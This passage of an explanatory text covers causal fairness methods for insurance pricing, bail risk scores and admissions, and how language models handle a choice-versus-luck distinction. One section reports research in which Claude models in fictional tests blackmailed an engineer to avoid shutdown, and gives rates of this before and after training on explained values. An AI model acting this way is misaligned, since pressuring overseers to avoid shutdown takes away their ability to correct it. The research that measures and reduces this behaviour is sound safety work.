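These figures assume that going without cover is the only alternative. If a competitor charged full cost, every day worker would leave under the averaged price too. Lindholm and colleagues mention this danger, which insurers call adverse selection, but don't try to solve it. An insurer can follow Roemer only if the law makes all insurers do the same and requires everyone to buy cover, or if somebody else pays the subsidy.

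Both methods require the insurer to record who works shifts. Averaging needs this information only for the people in the training data, so the insurer can quote a new customer a price without asking about her job. The distance price also requires knowing each new customer's job. Under it, a day worker who makes 8 night trips pays 250, while a shift worker who makes the same number pays 170. The day worker could save 80 by claiming to work shifts, so the insurer would have to check.

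Shift work is not a protected trait, so an insurer may be free to charge these two drivers differently. If it used ethnicity in the same way, two customers with identical driving records would pay different prices because of their ethnicity. That looks like direct discrimination, and EU law already bars insurers from charging men and women different prices because of their sex. The law can therefore prevent Roemer's correction for the traits where people most want it.

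### Taking race out of predictions about bail

Courts in the United States have a similar problem when they use a risk score to help decide whether to release a defendant before trial. The makers of these scores leave out race. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, tested whether this omission makes the scores neutral, using the records of 264,379 Black and white men whom New York City courts released between 2008 and 2013. The outcome was failure to appear in court, and the rate was 10% for white defendants and 16% for Black defendants.

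Every input Yang and Dobbie tested correlated with race, including age, the current charge and earlier convictions, so a rule that excluded all such inputs would leave nothing to predict with. They proposed two alternatives. The *colorblinding-inputs* model is the averaging method under another name. They fitted it with race included, then made predictions without using any individual's race. For the *minorities-as-whites* model, they estimated the weights from white defendants only and applied them to everyone. The table shows how some features change the predicted chance of missing court, in percentage points.

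| Feature | Fitted with race | Fitted without race | Fitted on white defendants only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years older | −2.6 | −2.8 | −1.2 |
| Drunk-driving charge | −6.4 | −7.2 | −4.2 |
| Property charge | −1.3 | −1.5 | +2.6 |
| One more past failure to appear | +2.4 | +2.4 | +2.8 |

A model that leaves out race underestimates the risk associated with a drunk-driving charge, because 12% of the white defendants faced one, compared with only 4% of the Black defendants. Yang and Dobbie conclude that both of their models would lead to substantially fewer Black defendants being detained than the scores courts commonly use.

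Adding or removing race changes no weight by more than 0.8 percentage points, though with so many defendants even tiny changes are statistically significant. The white-only model differs far more, but removing proxies is not the only reason. Using it also means assuming that what a property charge predicts about white men is the right standard for everybody.

Neither model takes into account how a defendant got a criminal record. Black defendants had an average of 0.59 earlier felony convictions and white defendants 0.22. Yang and Dobbie acknowledge that biased policing may explain part of a person's criminal history, yet their colorblinding model keeps the full weight on convictions. A follower of Roemer would want to compare each defendant's record with the records of others whom the police treated the same way.

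Yang and Dobbie's models use race only to estimate the weights, so two defendants who differ only in race get the same score. Most lawyers believe that a government algorithm may not use race in any form, but Yang and Dobbie argue that ignoring race is what allows it to influence the score through other features. Their argument is statistically sound, but courts may not accept it. When they wrote, universities could still count an applicant's race as one factor among many, and the Supreme Court ended that in 2023.

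### Constraining the fit

Averaging changes a model's predictions after training. Nabi and Shpitser instead constrain the model during training, choosing the one that best fits the data among those in which the unfair path-specific effect is close to zero.

This can bring back the problem of the blind model. Suppose the insurer objects only to the direct effect of shift work and sets the coefficient on shift work to zero. The best-fitting line under that constraint is $91.6 + 14.8N$, the same as if the insurer had deleted the column. To get the averaged price, the insurer also has to hold the slope on night trips at 10.

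If the insurer objects to both paths, the best-fitting line under the constraint is $170 + 10N - 80S$, which is the distance price in another form. But Nabi and Shpitser average over night trips instead, because the constraint can also change the model's equation for those trips, and a real customer's trips don't follow the changed equation.

Discarding a person's record makes predictions less accurate. Chiappa and Gillam describe Nabi and Shpitser's test on a dataset of 48,842 people, which involved predicting who earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. When Nabi and Shpitser removed the direct effect of sex and the effect that runs through marital status, accuracy fell from 82% to 72%. A model that gives everyone the same answer would do about as well.

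Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*, designed a method that controls both slopes. They wanted it to work for continuous traits such as age, where comparing every pair of ages would be impractical. They first train an ordinary neural network, $\hat{y}_0$. Then they adjust a copy, $\hat{y}$, to minimise

$$L(\hat{y}, \hat{y}_0) + \lambda_1 \left|\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial x}\right| + \lambda_2 \left|\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial w} - \frac{\partial \hat{y}_0}{\partial w}\right|,$$

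where $x$ is the trait and $w$ is a feature the model may use. The term $L$ keeps the new predictions near the old ones. The penalty with weight $\lambda_1$ makes the prediction insensitive to the trait, and the one with weight $\lambda_2$ stops the allowed feature from taking over the trait's influence.

They also proved when a model can meet both demands exactly. If the unfair path is the trait's direct effect, a fair predictor exists if and only if

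$$\frac{\partial^2}{\partial w\,\partial x} E[Y \mid w, x, \ldots] = 0.$$

In words, the trait $x$ must not change how much the expected outcome varies with the allowed feature $w$. If a prediction does not depend on $x$, neither does its slope on $w$. That slope must equal the true slope, so the true slope cannot depend on $x$ either. Conversely, if the true slope does not depend on $x$, the expected outcome is a function of $w$ plus a function of $x$. The designer can then fix $x$ in the second function, which gives a prediction that has the true slope on $w$ and does not depend on $x$.

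For the car insurer, the condition holds if bad roads add a fixed 60, and the fair price is then $130 + 10N$. It fails if a night trip costs 10 on good roads and 15 on bad ones, because no single charge per trip can equal both. Fleurbaey's principles of compensation and natural reward conflict when the condition fails. More data or a larger network won't remove this conflict, so the designer has to make a moral choice.

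In simulations where the condition held, Edström and colleagues compared their method with a simpler one that penalised only the trait's influence. The simpler method cut the slopes on two allowed features from about 1 to about 0.5, because those features absorbed part of the trait's negative effect. When the researchers made the outcome a product of the trait and the two features, strengthening the penalties improved one kind of fairness but worsened the other, as the theorem predicts. Averaging over the trait predicted poorly in this case because the trait's mean was zero, which made everyone's prediction roughly zero.

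They then used the COMPAS data on reoffending. They treated the direct effects of race, sex and age as unfair, but allowed earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge to influence the prediction.

| Method | Accuracy | Remaining influence of the traits | Distortion of the allowed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Both penalties, equally strong | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
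| Both penalties, weaker on distortion | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Penalty on the traits only | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Averaging | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.34 |

Equal penalties gave the best compromise, although the differences in accuracy among the four constrained models are within the margin of error. The comparison slightly disadvantages averaging, because Edström and colleagues used the most common value in the data for race and sex instead of a true average, so the model scored everybody as an African American man. Their own method also has a weakness with traits that take only two values. After equal penalties, the measured influence of sex was 0.01, but switching a person's recorded sex changed the model's raw score by 0.11 on average. The slope can be small at both values even when the difference in score between them is large, so they recommend penalising that difference directly for such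 traits.

### Correcting the records

An insurer can correct the data that go into the model instead of constraining the model itself. Chiappa and Gillam subtract the unfair effect from each mediator, following the order of the causal diagram. If being a woman affects marital status, and marital status affects education, they correct marital status first and then use the corrected value to work out what education would have been.

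To check how much information the correction loses, they altered the Berkeley admissions data so that sex directly affected who got in. A model that used both sex and department was 71.6% accurate, and one that used only department was 67.9% accurate. Their method reached 67.1%, close to the best a model could do without the unfair path. On the income data, their method was between 79% and 80% accurate after they removed most of the trait's influence, so it kept much of the accuracy that Nabi and Shpitser's approach lost.

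The method depends on the right equations. Suppose shift work adds 12 night trips a month for young drivers and 4 for older ones, but the insurer assumes it adds 8 for everyone. The correction then leaves four job-related trips in young shift workers' records and removes four trips from older workers' records that did not come from their job. Chiappa and Gillam noticed that errors like this can make the leftover part of a person's record depend on the trait again, so they added a penalty that pushes the leftover parts to have the same distribution in each group. Training for too long with this penalty reduced accuracy on the income data to 74%, no better than giving everyone the same answer. The penalty also compares whole groups, so it can miss errors that cancel out within a group.

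*Fair data adaptation with quantile preservation* (Plečko and Meinshausen, 2020), the basis of the software package fairadapt, preserves a person's rank instead of subtracting an average. The software goes through the mediators in causal order. For each one, it ranks each person among people in the same circumstances, as Roemer does, and replaces the person's value with the one at that rank in a reference group. A shift worker who makes more night trips than 84% of shift workers gets the number of trips that exceeds 84% of day workers. The software also corrects the outcomes in the training data, and the designer can then train any ordinary model on the result.

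### A model that needs no diagram

Correcting mediators requires a causal diagram, which few insurers could draw with confidence. In *FairPFN*, Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this requirement. FairPFN is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, but it reads tables instead of text. The researchers trained it on about 1.5 million invented causal systems. For each one, they did the following.

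1. They generated a random causal system in which a trait with two values affects other variables.
2. They drew a table of people from it, including an outcome that the trait had influenced.
3. They cut every arrow leaving the trait and computed the outcome each person would then have had.
4. They showed FairPFN the influenced table and trained it to predict the outcomes from step 3.

Training took about three days on a single graphics card. A user then gives FairPFN a table and says which column is the trait, and the model makes predictions without further training. In effect, it averages over the simple causal systems that could plausibly have produced the table.

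Robertson and colleagues tested it on 600 artificial datasets for which they knew the true causal effects. In 40% of them, no competing method was both fairer and more accurate, although some of the competitors had access to the true causal system. An effect of up to 0.2 on the predicted probability sometimes remained, mostly in datasets with fewer than 250 people. On two real datasets, about law school admissions and income, the average remaining effect was below 0.01. But to measure that, the researchers had to assume a causal diagram for each dataset, so the accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy of those diagrams.

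FairPFN would be of limited use to the car insurer. It predicts yes-or-no outcomes, not costs, and handles only one trait with two values. Removing the effect of race from the law school predictions made them more closely related to sex. FairPFN also removes the whole effect of a trait, so it can implement something like Roemer's view but not Barry's. It assumes that nothing else in the data causes the trait, which is false if some people take night jobs because they like driving at night. In tests where this assumption was false, FairPFN behaved like an ordinary predictor and left the unfairness in place. A user who had no diagram would have no warning of this.

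### Rules that everyone would want to change

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, raised an objection to the whole approach. They studied decisions about scarce places, such as college admissions, under a range of causal definitions of fairness. They proved that, for almost every possible population of applicants, a policy that satisfies one of these definitions is *strongly Pareto dominated*. This means there is another policy, with the same number of places, that everyone whose preferences fall within a broad class would prefer. In the admissions case, the class covers anyone who values academic preparation, diversity or both, and sees neither as bad.

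Under one prominent definition of fairness, which is close to counterfactual fairness, the college may have to admit every applicant with the same probability, whatever her grades. For the applicants whose records give them the highest chance of admission, the definition requires that chance to equal the average chance they would have had if they had been of another race. Nobody knows exactly what their records would then have been, so suppose any record was possible. An average can equal the maximum only if every value in it is the maximum, so every record must give the same chance of admission.

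An invented example shows what is wrong with the lottery. A college has 100 places and two groups of 100 applicants, the second of them disadvantaged. Strong applicants have a 90% chance of graduating and weaker ones 50%. The first group has 50 strong applicants and the second has 25. A lottery admits about 50 from each group, and 65 of them graduate. If the college instead takes the top half of each group, 80 graduate. If it then swaps one strong applicant from the first group for a weaker one from the second, it admits more disadvantaged students than the lottery does and still has about 15 more graduates.

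Defenders of causal fairness can point out that Roemer's rule would admit exactly the top half of each group. It avoids the lottery by assuming that people would keep their rank if they changed groups, which determines what their records would have been. The car insurer's equations likewise determine what a driver would do in another job. The distance price is counterfactually fair and still varies from driver to driver. Avoiding the lottery this way requires an assumption about individuals that no data can confirm.

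They can also question which preferences the theorem covers. Someone may object to how a policy treats an applicant, and not only to the make-up of the class it produces. The theorem doesn't cover her preferences, so it can't show that she would reject the constrained policy. This reply is fair, but it weakens when that policy also harms the people it is supposed to protect.

The theorem concerns places. Prices are different because what one customer saves another has to pay, so day workers and shift workers will usually disagree about which price is better. But if the law lets people go without cover, the distance price can still lead to a result that nobody wants. Once the day workers cancel, the insurer has to raise the average price for shift workers from 210 to 280. Each shift worker then pays what she would have paid under full-cost pricing, and the day workers have no insurance.

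## Getting a language model to apply the distinction

A designer who trains a predictor on a table can name every column in it. Suppose the car insurer also lets customers dispute their premiums by letter, and uses a language model to read each letter and recommend a charge. One customer writes that she gets off the ward at seven and the first bus home leaves at nine. It is obvious from the letter that she works nights, though she never says so.

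### Why there is no column to delete

The insurer could strip job titles from the letters, but the ward and the bus times would remain. Removing those too would remove the explanation that a luck egalitarian most wants to hear. Averaging over shift work would be no easier, because the insurer would have to rewrite each letter as a day worker might have written it, and decide which sentences come from the writer's job and which come from the writer herself.

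Researchers can now see some of these inferences inside the models. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. The descriptions included traits of the user, such as gender or occupation, that the context only implied. A trait can be present in the activations without changing the answer, so the insurer would still have to test the recommendations.

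Dialect can also influence a model without anyone mentioning it. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) describes work by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues in which models openly expressed positive attitudes towards African Americans, but highly negative ones when only dialect signalled race. Training the models on human feedback appeared to widen this gap. A designer who has decided that nobody should pay more because of their dialect can leave it out of a pricing formula, but it will still be present in any customer's letter that a model reads.

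### Putting the principle in the prompt

The simplest approach is to tell the model to charge customers only for what they chose. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested similar instructions on four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models had to divide goods, and sometimes money, among a few people who valued the goods differently. When the prompt did not ask for fairness, the models mostly maximised the total value. When it gave them a persona that cared about a particular kind of fairness, their divisions often failed to meet that standard, although GPT-4o was more consistent than the others.

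These models are old, and part of their difficulty may have been the arithmetic. But "what they chose" lacks the exact definition that standards such as equal outcomes have. An insurer that used only that phrase would leave the model to pick between Barry's view and Roemer's, perhaps differently for each letter.

The wording of the question matters too. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) told models that they were pirates who had received a share of some treasure, then read the reasoning of three of the models. When these models could see everyone's shares and were asked whether their own was acceptable, their reasoning considered whether it was a fair fraction of the total or whether they would prefer someone else's. When they were asked whether they wanted to swap, their reasoning was mostly about their own gain. An insurer that asks a model "Is this charge acceptable?"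 may therefore get an answer based on a different principle than if it asked "Should she pay less than he does?"

Asking a model to reason first does not reliably help. In *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026) had models write short stories about invented people and measured how closely the differences between groups in the stories matched those in real or simulated populations. They compared three kinds of prompt with their own procedure. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, in the total difference between groups on the last outcome in each causal diagram, such as salary.

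| Model | Plain prompt | Prompt to reason first | Prompt with population statistics | External procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10.25 | 7.62 | 1.74 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3-8B | 4.14 | 8.92 | 12.42 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.06 | 2.19 | 1.83 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 4-31B | 8.45 | 8.99 | 8.96 | 0.66 |

Reasoning and statistics both helped the two Qwen models, but neither helped Llama or Gemma. One likely reason is that the models wrote each story separately, while a difference between groups exists only across many stories. A model told that 60% of people like the one in its story do not use marijuana may write "no" every time. In one run, Gemma had the right probabilities in its prompt and still gave the same answer about marijuana in every story.

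None of these prompts told the models to remove an effect, so the errors don't show how well such an instruction would work. Ignoring a person's sex may be easier than reproducing its influence accurately. But an insurer that wanted to keep one causal path and remove another would need the kind of control that the prompts didn't provide.

### A causal procedure around the model

The external procedure stops the language model from deciding who gets which attributes. In the main example, an analyst needs invented applicants to test an employment service. She asks for a story about a 40-year-old woman that includes the woman's education, employment and salary, and wants sex to influence employment and salary only through education. The procedure has five steps.

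1. A language model finds the variables in the request and notes which ones the analyst has supplied and which she wants filled in.
2. The procedure estimates from population data how these variables vary together. Here it uses a US census survey.
3. It takes a causal diagram from a library or asks a language model to propose one.
4. The analyst chooses which effects to remove and which variables to exempt. The procedure then adjusts the data with fairadapt, the software that preserves people's ranks.
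5. It draws one person's attributes from the adjusted data and tells the language model to write a story that contains them. If the story leaves one out, it asks again.

In step 4, the analyst can remove the direct effect of sex, the indirect effect through the other variables, and the spurious part from the association between sex and age. If she exempts education, the procedure keeps every path that passes through it, including the one from sex to education to employment to salary. It still removes the direct path from sex to salary and the path through employment alone. Exempting education is straightforward because no other mediator comes before it. Exempting employment but not education would require a stronger assumption, such as that people keep their ranks when their circumstances change.

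The car insurer could use the procedure to invent customers for staff training, with shift work in place of sex. Before the language model generated any customers, the insurer would have to choose between following Barry, which would mean exempting night trips, and following Roemer, which would mean exempting nothing.

Okanović and colleagues tested the procedure with the same four models on three US surveys and one simulated population, using 8,192 records from each. Two of the surveys concerned race, with outcomes such as marijuana use and diabetes. The third survey and the simulation concerned sex and salary. When the researchers removed all the effects, with no exemptions, the total disparity was statistically indistinguishable from zero in all 20 comparisons (five outcomes for each of four models). For the last outcome in each diagram, the average gap fell from 6.56 percentage points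 to 0.54. The direct, indirect and spurious parts were each small as well, so the result did not come from large effects cancelling out. However, the researchers ran each setting only once, and their confidence intervals leave out variation between runs.

The evidence for keeping some paths and removing others is weaker. In the simulated population, women were 9.27 points more likely than men to earn less than 50,000 dollars. With education exempt and everything else removed, a gap of 4.15 points remained, which is reasonable because the analyst had chosen to keep part of the gap. But when the researchers tried to remove only the direct effect, which the exemption doesn't cover, 2.25 of its 6.65 points remained. When they tried to remove only the indirect effect, it rose from 6.96 points to 7.26, although the part that runs through employment alone should have disappeared. They acknowledge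 that they cannot use their totals to separate the effects the analyst permitted from any the procedure failed to remove.

The four language models gave similar results because a statistical model had already chosen each person's education and salary, and the language models only had to put these values into sentences. The stories kept between 98.7% and 99.99% of the chosen values. This is good evidence that language models can write up a record faithfully, but the task did not require them to distinguish choice from circumstance. The measurements also covered only the listed attributes, so a story could give a woman a fair salary and still describe her in stereotypes.

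The procedure needs population data, which may not exist or may not represent the people concerned. It also needs a credible causal diagram, and Okanović and colleagues tested whether language models could supply one from the names of the variables. They used 12 reference diagrams, including ones for lending and insurance, and presented each in five different orders. GPT-6 Astra reproduced the whole diagram 85% of the time, Gemma 60% and Llama 12%. Some of the failures were reasonable disagreements. In the census example, the reference diagram has working hours influencing the type of employer, while Astra always drew the arrow the other way, and the correct direction cannot be determined from the variable names.

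Okanović and colleagues tested the procedure on generated profiles, not on decisions about real applicants. An invented woman can be given the salary she would have had if sex made no difference, but a real applicant's sex may already have affected her salary. The researchers suggest overwriting such facts with adjusted ones. The insurer could do this with numbers, changing a shift worker's nine night trips to one before the model reads her file, but it would also have to rewrite her letter, which may describe all nine.

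### Training the model on reasons

An insurer could instead train the model to apply the principle itself. The best evidence on how to do this comes from a different problem. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, worked at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They wanted to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut it down. They trained an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on various sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three such dilemmas. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

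| Training examples | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also explains its values | about 3% |
| 85 million tokens of dilemmas with explanations | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour without reasons had little effect, even though the examples closely resembled the test. Training on conversations in which the AI advised a human facing a dilemma matched the best result with about a twenty-eighth of the text. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader set of audits, which training on test-like cases had not improved. The result depended heavily on the quality of the explanations. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit its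 constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When they skipped this step, the rate was 19%.

They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, this reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. But the trained models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, so they had not fully adopted the character in the documents.

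To copy the method, the car insurer could write conversations in which a manager asks whether to charge a nurse for driving to a night shift, and the reply explains the answer. Almost everybody agrees that blackmail is wrong, so the reasons in Anthropic's examples mostly supported the same conclusion, but there are good reasons both for and against charging the nurse. If some replies followed Barry and others Roemer, the model might learn to discuss her case well and still charge her a different amount each time.

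Anthropic's researchers are not confident that training of this kind carries over to new situations. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had described some methods that do carry over, but warned that they had tested them in a limited set of situations. Neither publication tested whether a model can distinguish responsibility from luck, and a model could learn to refuse blackmail in every situation while still treating night-shift work as a lifestyle choice.

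Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report a more hopeful result in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents devise training methods against ten known faults, such as deception and flattery of the user. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against, in long test conversations and on larger models. But the agents could measure their progress because public benchmarks for these faults already existed. To use this approach, an insurer would first need a good test of whether a model separates choice from luck.

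### How models divide money now

Models already make distributive judgements without special training, but most tests of these judgements concern goods that nobody earned. Hosseini and Khanna found that the four models they tested rarely minimised inequality when they had to work out a division themselves, whereas people often did. But GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently picked the most equal division when choosing from a menu. Because their preference changed with the format of the question, it is a poor basis for setting premiums.

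Newer models still answer differently from people. Han and colleagues gave models the same pirate problems that 150 people had answered. The answers of GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest of the main models, matched those of the corresponding person 61% of the time, compared with 67% for Phi-4, a much smaller model. When the researchers trained two models on the human answers, the models mostly learned to give the most common answer rather than the range of answers people gave. The problems left out need and merit, and the pirates had done nothing to deserve a larger or smaller share.

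Lukk's benchmark comes closer to the luck egalitarian's question. It contains 600 requests for help with rent, medical bills or education, and varies the cause of the need. In one set, a tenant cannot pay the rent because he lost his job after months of weak sales, quit in the hope of finding something better, or missed too many shifts through drinking. In another version, the drinker has started treatment and been sober for more than 30 days. Lukk asked 14 models to divide $10,000 among several such people.

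| Comparison | Average difference in dollars |
|---|---|
| External cause over the person's own choice | 469 |
| The person's own choice over a stigmatised cause, such as drinking | 691 |
| Stigmatised cause with an attempt to change over one without | 795 |

The first difference is roughly what a luck egalitarian would expect. The other two are larger and harder to justify on that view. The tenant who quit made a deliberate choice, while the drinker may have a craving that Dworkin would treat as a handicap. Starting treatment does not change why the drinker lost his job, although it may make the money more likely to do lasting good. The models seem to respond to blame and sympathy as much as to choice.

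Lukk designed the benchmark around the way people in Western countries judge welfare claimants, and warns against treating agreement with those judgements as a standard of justice. The larger models mostly followed the pattern of those judgements more closely than the smallest ones did. The study had no human comparison group, one person wrote all the requests, and none of the requests describes someone whose behaviour results from an unchosen circumstance like shift work.

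### A test with paired letters

For the insurer's question, the pairs must consist of people with the same conduct but different circumstances. In one letter, a day worker reports making 12 night trips a month because he enjoys them. In the other, a shift worker also reports 12. Both drive on equally good roads, so the full charge for each driver's trips is 120. The shift worker's letter has three versions. The first establishes that she would make only 4 trips if she had a day job, the second does not include how many she would make, and the third establishes that she would still make 12.

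The day worker should pay 120 under each of the following rules, but the rules disagree about her.

| Rule for the shift worker | Would make 4 trips in a day job | Unknown | Would still make 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge for actual trips (Barry) | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Charge by rank among shift workers (Roemer) | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Charge for what she would do in a day job, and assume the average if unknown | 40 | 40 | 120 |
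| Charge for what she would do in a day job, but only if she can prove it | 40 | 120 | 120 |

The last rule is the burden of the doubt that Andre found among some of his human spectators. If the average charges in the three columns are $c_4$, $c_?$ and $c_{12}$, two differences summarise a model's behaviour:

$$\text{response to evidence} = c_{12} - c_4, \qquad \text{burden of the doubt} = c_? - c_4.$$

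Under Barry's and Roemer's rules, both differences are zero, and the level of the charge distinguishes the two rules. Under the third rule, the response to evidence is 80 and the burden of the doubt is zero. Under the fourth, both are 80. A model that follows none of the rules would produce a mixture of these patterns, or charges that vary widely between similar letters.

The pairs must not be obvious. Most models gave everyone an equal share when Lukk's requests differed only in the claimant's name. When the requests also told different stories, the average gap between white claimants and each other group rose from 36 dollars to 121, and the gap between men and women from 25 to 102. The insurer should never put both letters of a pair in one prompt, and should spread the differences across letters with varied stories. Some letters should include "I work nights" and others only mention the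 bus. The insurer should also ask for an amount in some trials and offer a menu in others, because Hosseini and Khanna found that changing the format can reverse a model's preference.

A separate test is needed to check whether sympathy affects the model's decisions. A nurse at a children's hospital and a dealer at a casino have the same claim under all four rules if they drive equally often and would do the same in a day job. If the model charges the dealer more, it is treating them differently because of their occupations.

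An insurer that has trained its model on night driving should also test it on a different kind of case, such as loan applications from people who paid their bills late. Some of them would have paid late whatever they earned, and others did so only because their employer paid them late. If the model penalises only the first group, it has probably learned a principle that covers both driving and borrowing. If it excuses a nurse who drives to night shifts but penalises a borrower whose wages arrived late, it has learned only about night driving.

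## Auditing a system that claims to honour the distinction

An auditor cannot establish that the car insurer charges only for conduct by comparing shift workers and day workers who make the same number of night trips. If the insurer uses the blind model, which charges $91.6 + 14.8N$ for $N$ night trips, both groups pay 210 for eight trips, and their prices match at every other number too. But a night trip costs the insurer only 10. The other 4.8 is the proxy effect of shift work, and the comparison cannot reveal it because both groups pay it.

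To find the 4.8, the auditor needs the drivers' claims as well as their prices. If she fits claims to night trips and job together, she gets a cost of 10 per trip, which she can compare with the 14.8 the insurer charges.

### Stating the claim

An insurer's claim that it "prices behaviour" is too vague to test on its own. In Barry's version, each night trip adds 10 to the price and nobody pays more for working shifts. In Roemer's version, the average shift worker pays the same as the average day worker. The averaged price, $130 + 10N$, satisfies Barry's version but not Roemer's.

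Colorado and New York expect insurers to test their models for unfair discrimination, but UNSW BusinessThink's *A four-step framework* reports the actuarial researcher Fei Huang's complaint that neither state's draft rules defined fairness. The auditor should therefore get the insurer to state which circumstances it has agreed not to charge for, which causal paths it still allows, and how large a departure from these limits it would accept.

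Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, want auditors to fix all these choices before they look at the data, because choosing a test afterwards undermines its stated error rates. Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, apply the same idea to the firm by proposing that a lender publish its causal diagram before using a model, mark each path as allowed or disallowed, and attach a digital fingerprint of the diagram to every decision. A lender later accused of sex discrimination could not then redraw the diagram so that the effect ran through education, although the fingerprint is no evidence that the original diagram was right.

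### Getting the decisions and the circumstances

The auditor should ask for the prices the insurer quoted, with the inputs and model version behind each one. The cost model alone is not enough. Huang points out in *When algorithms set your premium* that fair cost estimates can still lead to unfair prices, because an insurer may add a higher markup for people who are less likely to shop around.

Software that explains a model is a poor substitute for real quotes. One common tool, the partial dependence plot, sets a single feature to the same value for every customer and plots the average price as that value changes. Some of the resulting customers could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with 20 years of driving experience. Huang describes a demonstration by Giles Hooker that a firm can exploit this by adjusting the model's prices for impossible customers until the plot looks fair, while leaving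 real customers' prices unchanged.

Data on circumstances are harder to get. Auditors in the United States often have to infer race from names and addresses, and according to *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026), this can make a disparity look smaller or larger than it is. An auditor of the car insurer could make either error. Under the blind model, the average shift worker pays 118.4 more than the average day worker. If the auditor doesn't know anyone's job, she might count everybody with more than eight night trips as a shift worker. Assuming trips follow a bell curve, she would be right about nine times in ten. But she would misclassify the day workers who drive a lot at night and the shift workers who don't, so she would measure a gap of about 126. With a staff list in which the same share of entries were wrong at random, she would measure about 97.

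It would be better to ask a sample of customers about their jobs. Lindholm and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which a neural network estimated costs for each group even though the insurer knew the protected trait of only some policyholders. A weakness of sampling is that the people who answer may differ from those who don't.

### Measuring the raw gap

The raw gap is the difference between groups before any adjustment. It shows an organisation where to look, but not who is responsible for what. DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, did not know its raw gap for years.

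DUO pays a larger grant to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023, it used a risk score to help decide whose living arrangements to check, and inspectors visited some of these students at home. The score had three criteria. Vocational students scored higher than university students, younger students higher than older ones, and students who lived near their parents higher than those who lived far away. Ethnic origin was not one of the criteria, and a designer might well label choosing a course or an address as conduct.

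In 2023, Dutch journalists reported that nearly all students whom lawyers had defended against accusations of grant fraud came from migrant families. Court cases are not a representative sample, and DUO, the agency that pays the grants, had no records of students' origins. The non-profit Algorithm Audit therefore used figures from the national statistics office to analyse the risk scores of more than 250,000 students. Students with a non-European migration background received higher scores than students of Dutch origin, and DUO selected them for checks more often. The government apologised in 2024, accepted that the checks had been indirectly discriminatory, and set aside 61 million euros to compensate more than 10,000 students.

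A luck egalitarian would object to these criteria even if they had affected every ethnic group equally. DUO wanted to punish cheating, but the score did not measure it. A student might have lived near her parents because rents were high elsewhere, or been in vocational training because of the school she went to. Even if she was honest, she had to convince an inspector, while a cheat whose parents lived far away was less likely to be inspected.

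Huang and Hooker's study of car insurance in Illinois also starts with a raw gap. The news organisation ProPublica had collected 31,382 quotes from 34 insurers for the same imaginary customer, a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit, no accidents and a 2016 Toyota Camry. Only her address changed, across 923 ZIP codes. The average quote was 482 dollars a year in the 104 ZIP codes where at least half the residents were not white, and 356 dollars elsewhere. Quotes were therefore 35% higher in those 104 ZIP codes, although insured losses per vehicle were only 12% higher. When Huang and Hooker compared areas with similar losses and allowed separately for Chicago, all 34 insurers still charged more in the minority areas, by between 34 and 158 dollars.

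An ordinary significance test checks only whether such a gap could be zero, so an unfair insurer can pass because the sample is small, and a huge sample can make a fair insurer fail over a few cents. Huang and Hooker put the burden of proof on the firm. The auditor chooses a tolerance $\delta$, the largest acceptable gap, then computes a confidence interval for the gap and gives one of three verdicts.

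- *Pass*, if the whole interval lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$.
- *Fail*, if the whole interval lies outside that range.
- *Insufficient information*, if the interval crosses either limit.

The audit set the tolerance at 5% of the average premium, or 18.51 dollars, and also required the ratio between the two groups' prices to stay between 0.8 and 1.25. All 34 insurers failed. The insurer with the smallest gap charged 9% more in minority areas, so it would have passed if the ratio had been the only test.

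Insurers had already disputed ProPublica's use of these data. *I.I.I.: Why ProPublica Auto Insurance Report Is Inaccurate, Unfair and Irresponsible* (Insurance Journal, 2017) objected to comparing the losses of all drivers in a ZIP code with the premium of one person. The objection would matter if a careful teacher's risk relative to her neighbours' were higher in minority areas than elsewhere, which the data cannot rule out. The losses also date from 2012 to 2014, while the quotes date from 2017. According to UNSW BusinessThink, Huang has said that the example illustrates the method and is not a judgement on any insurer.

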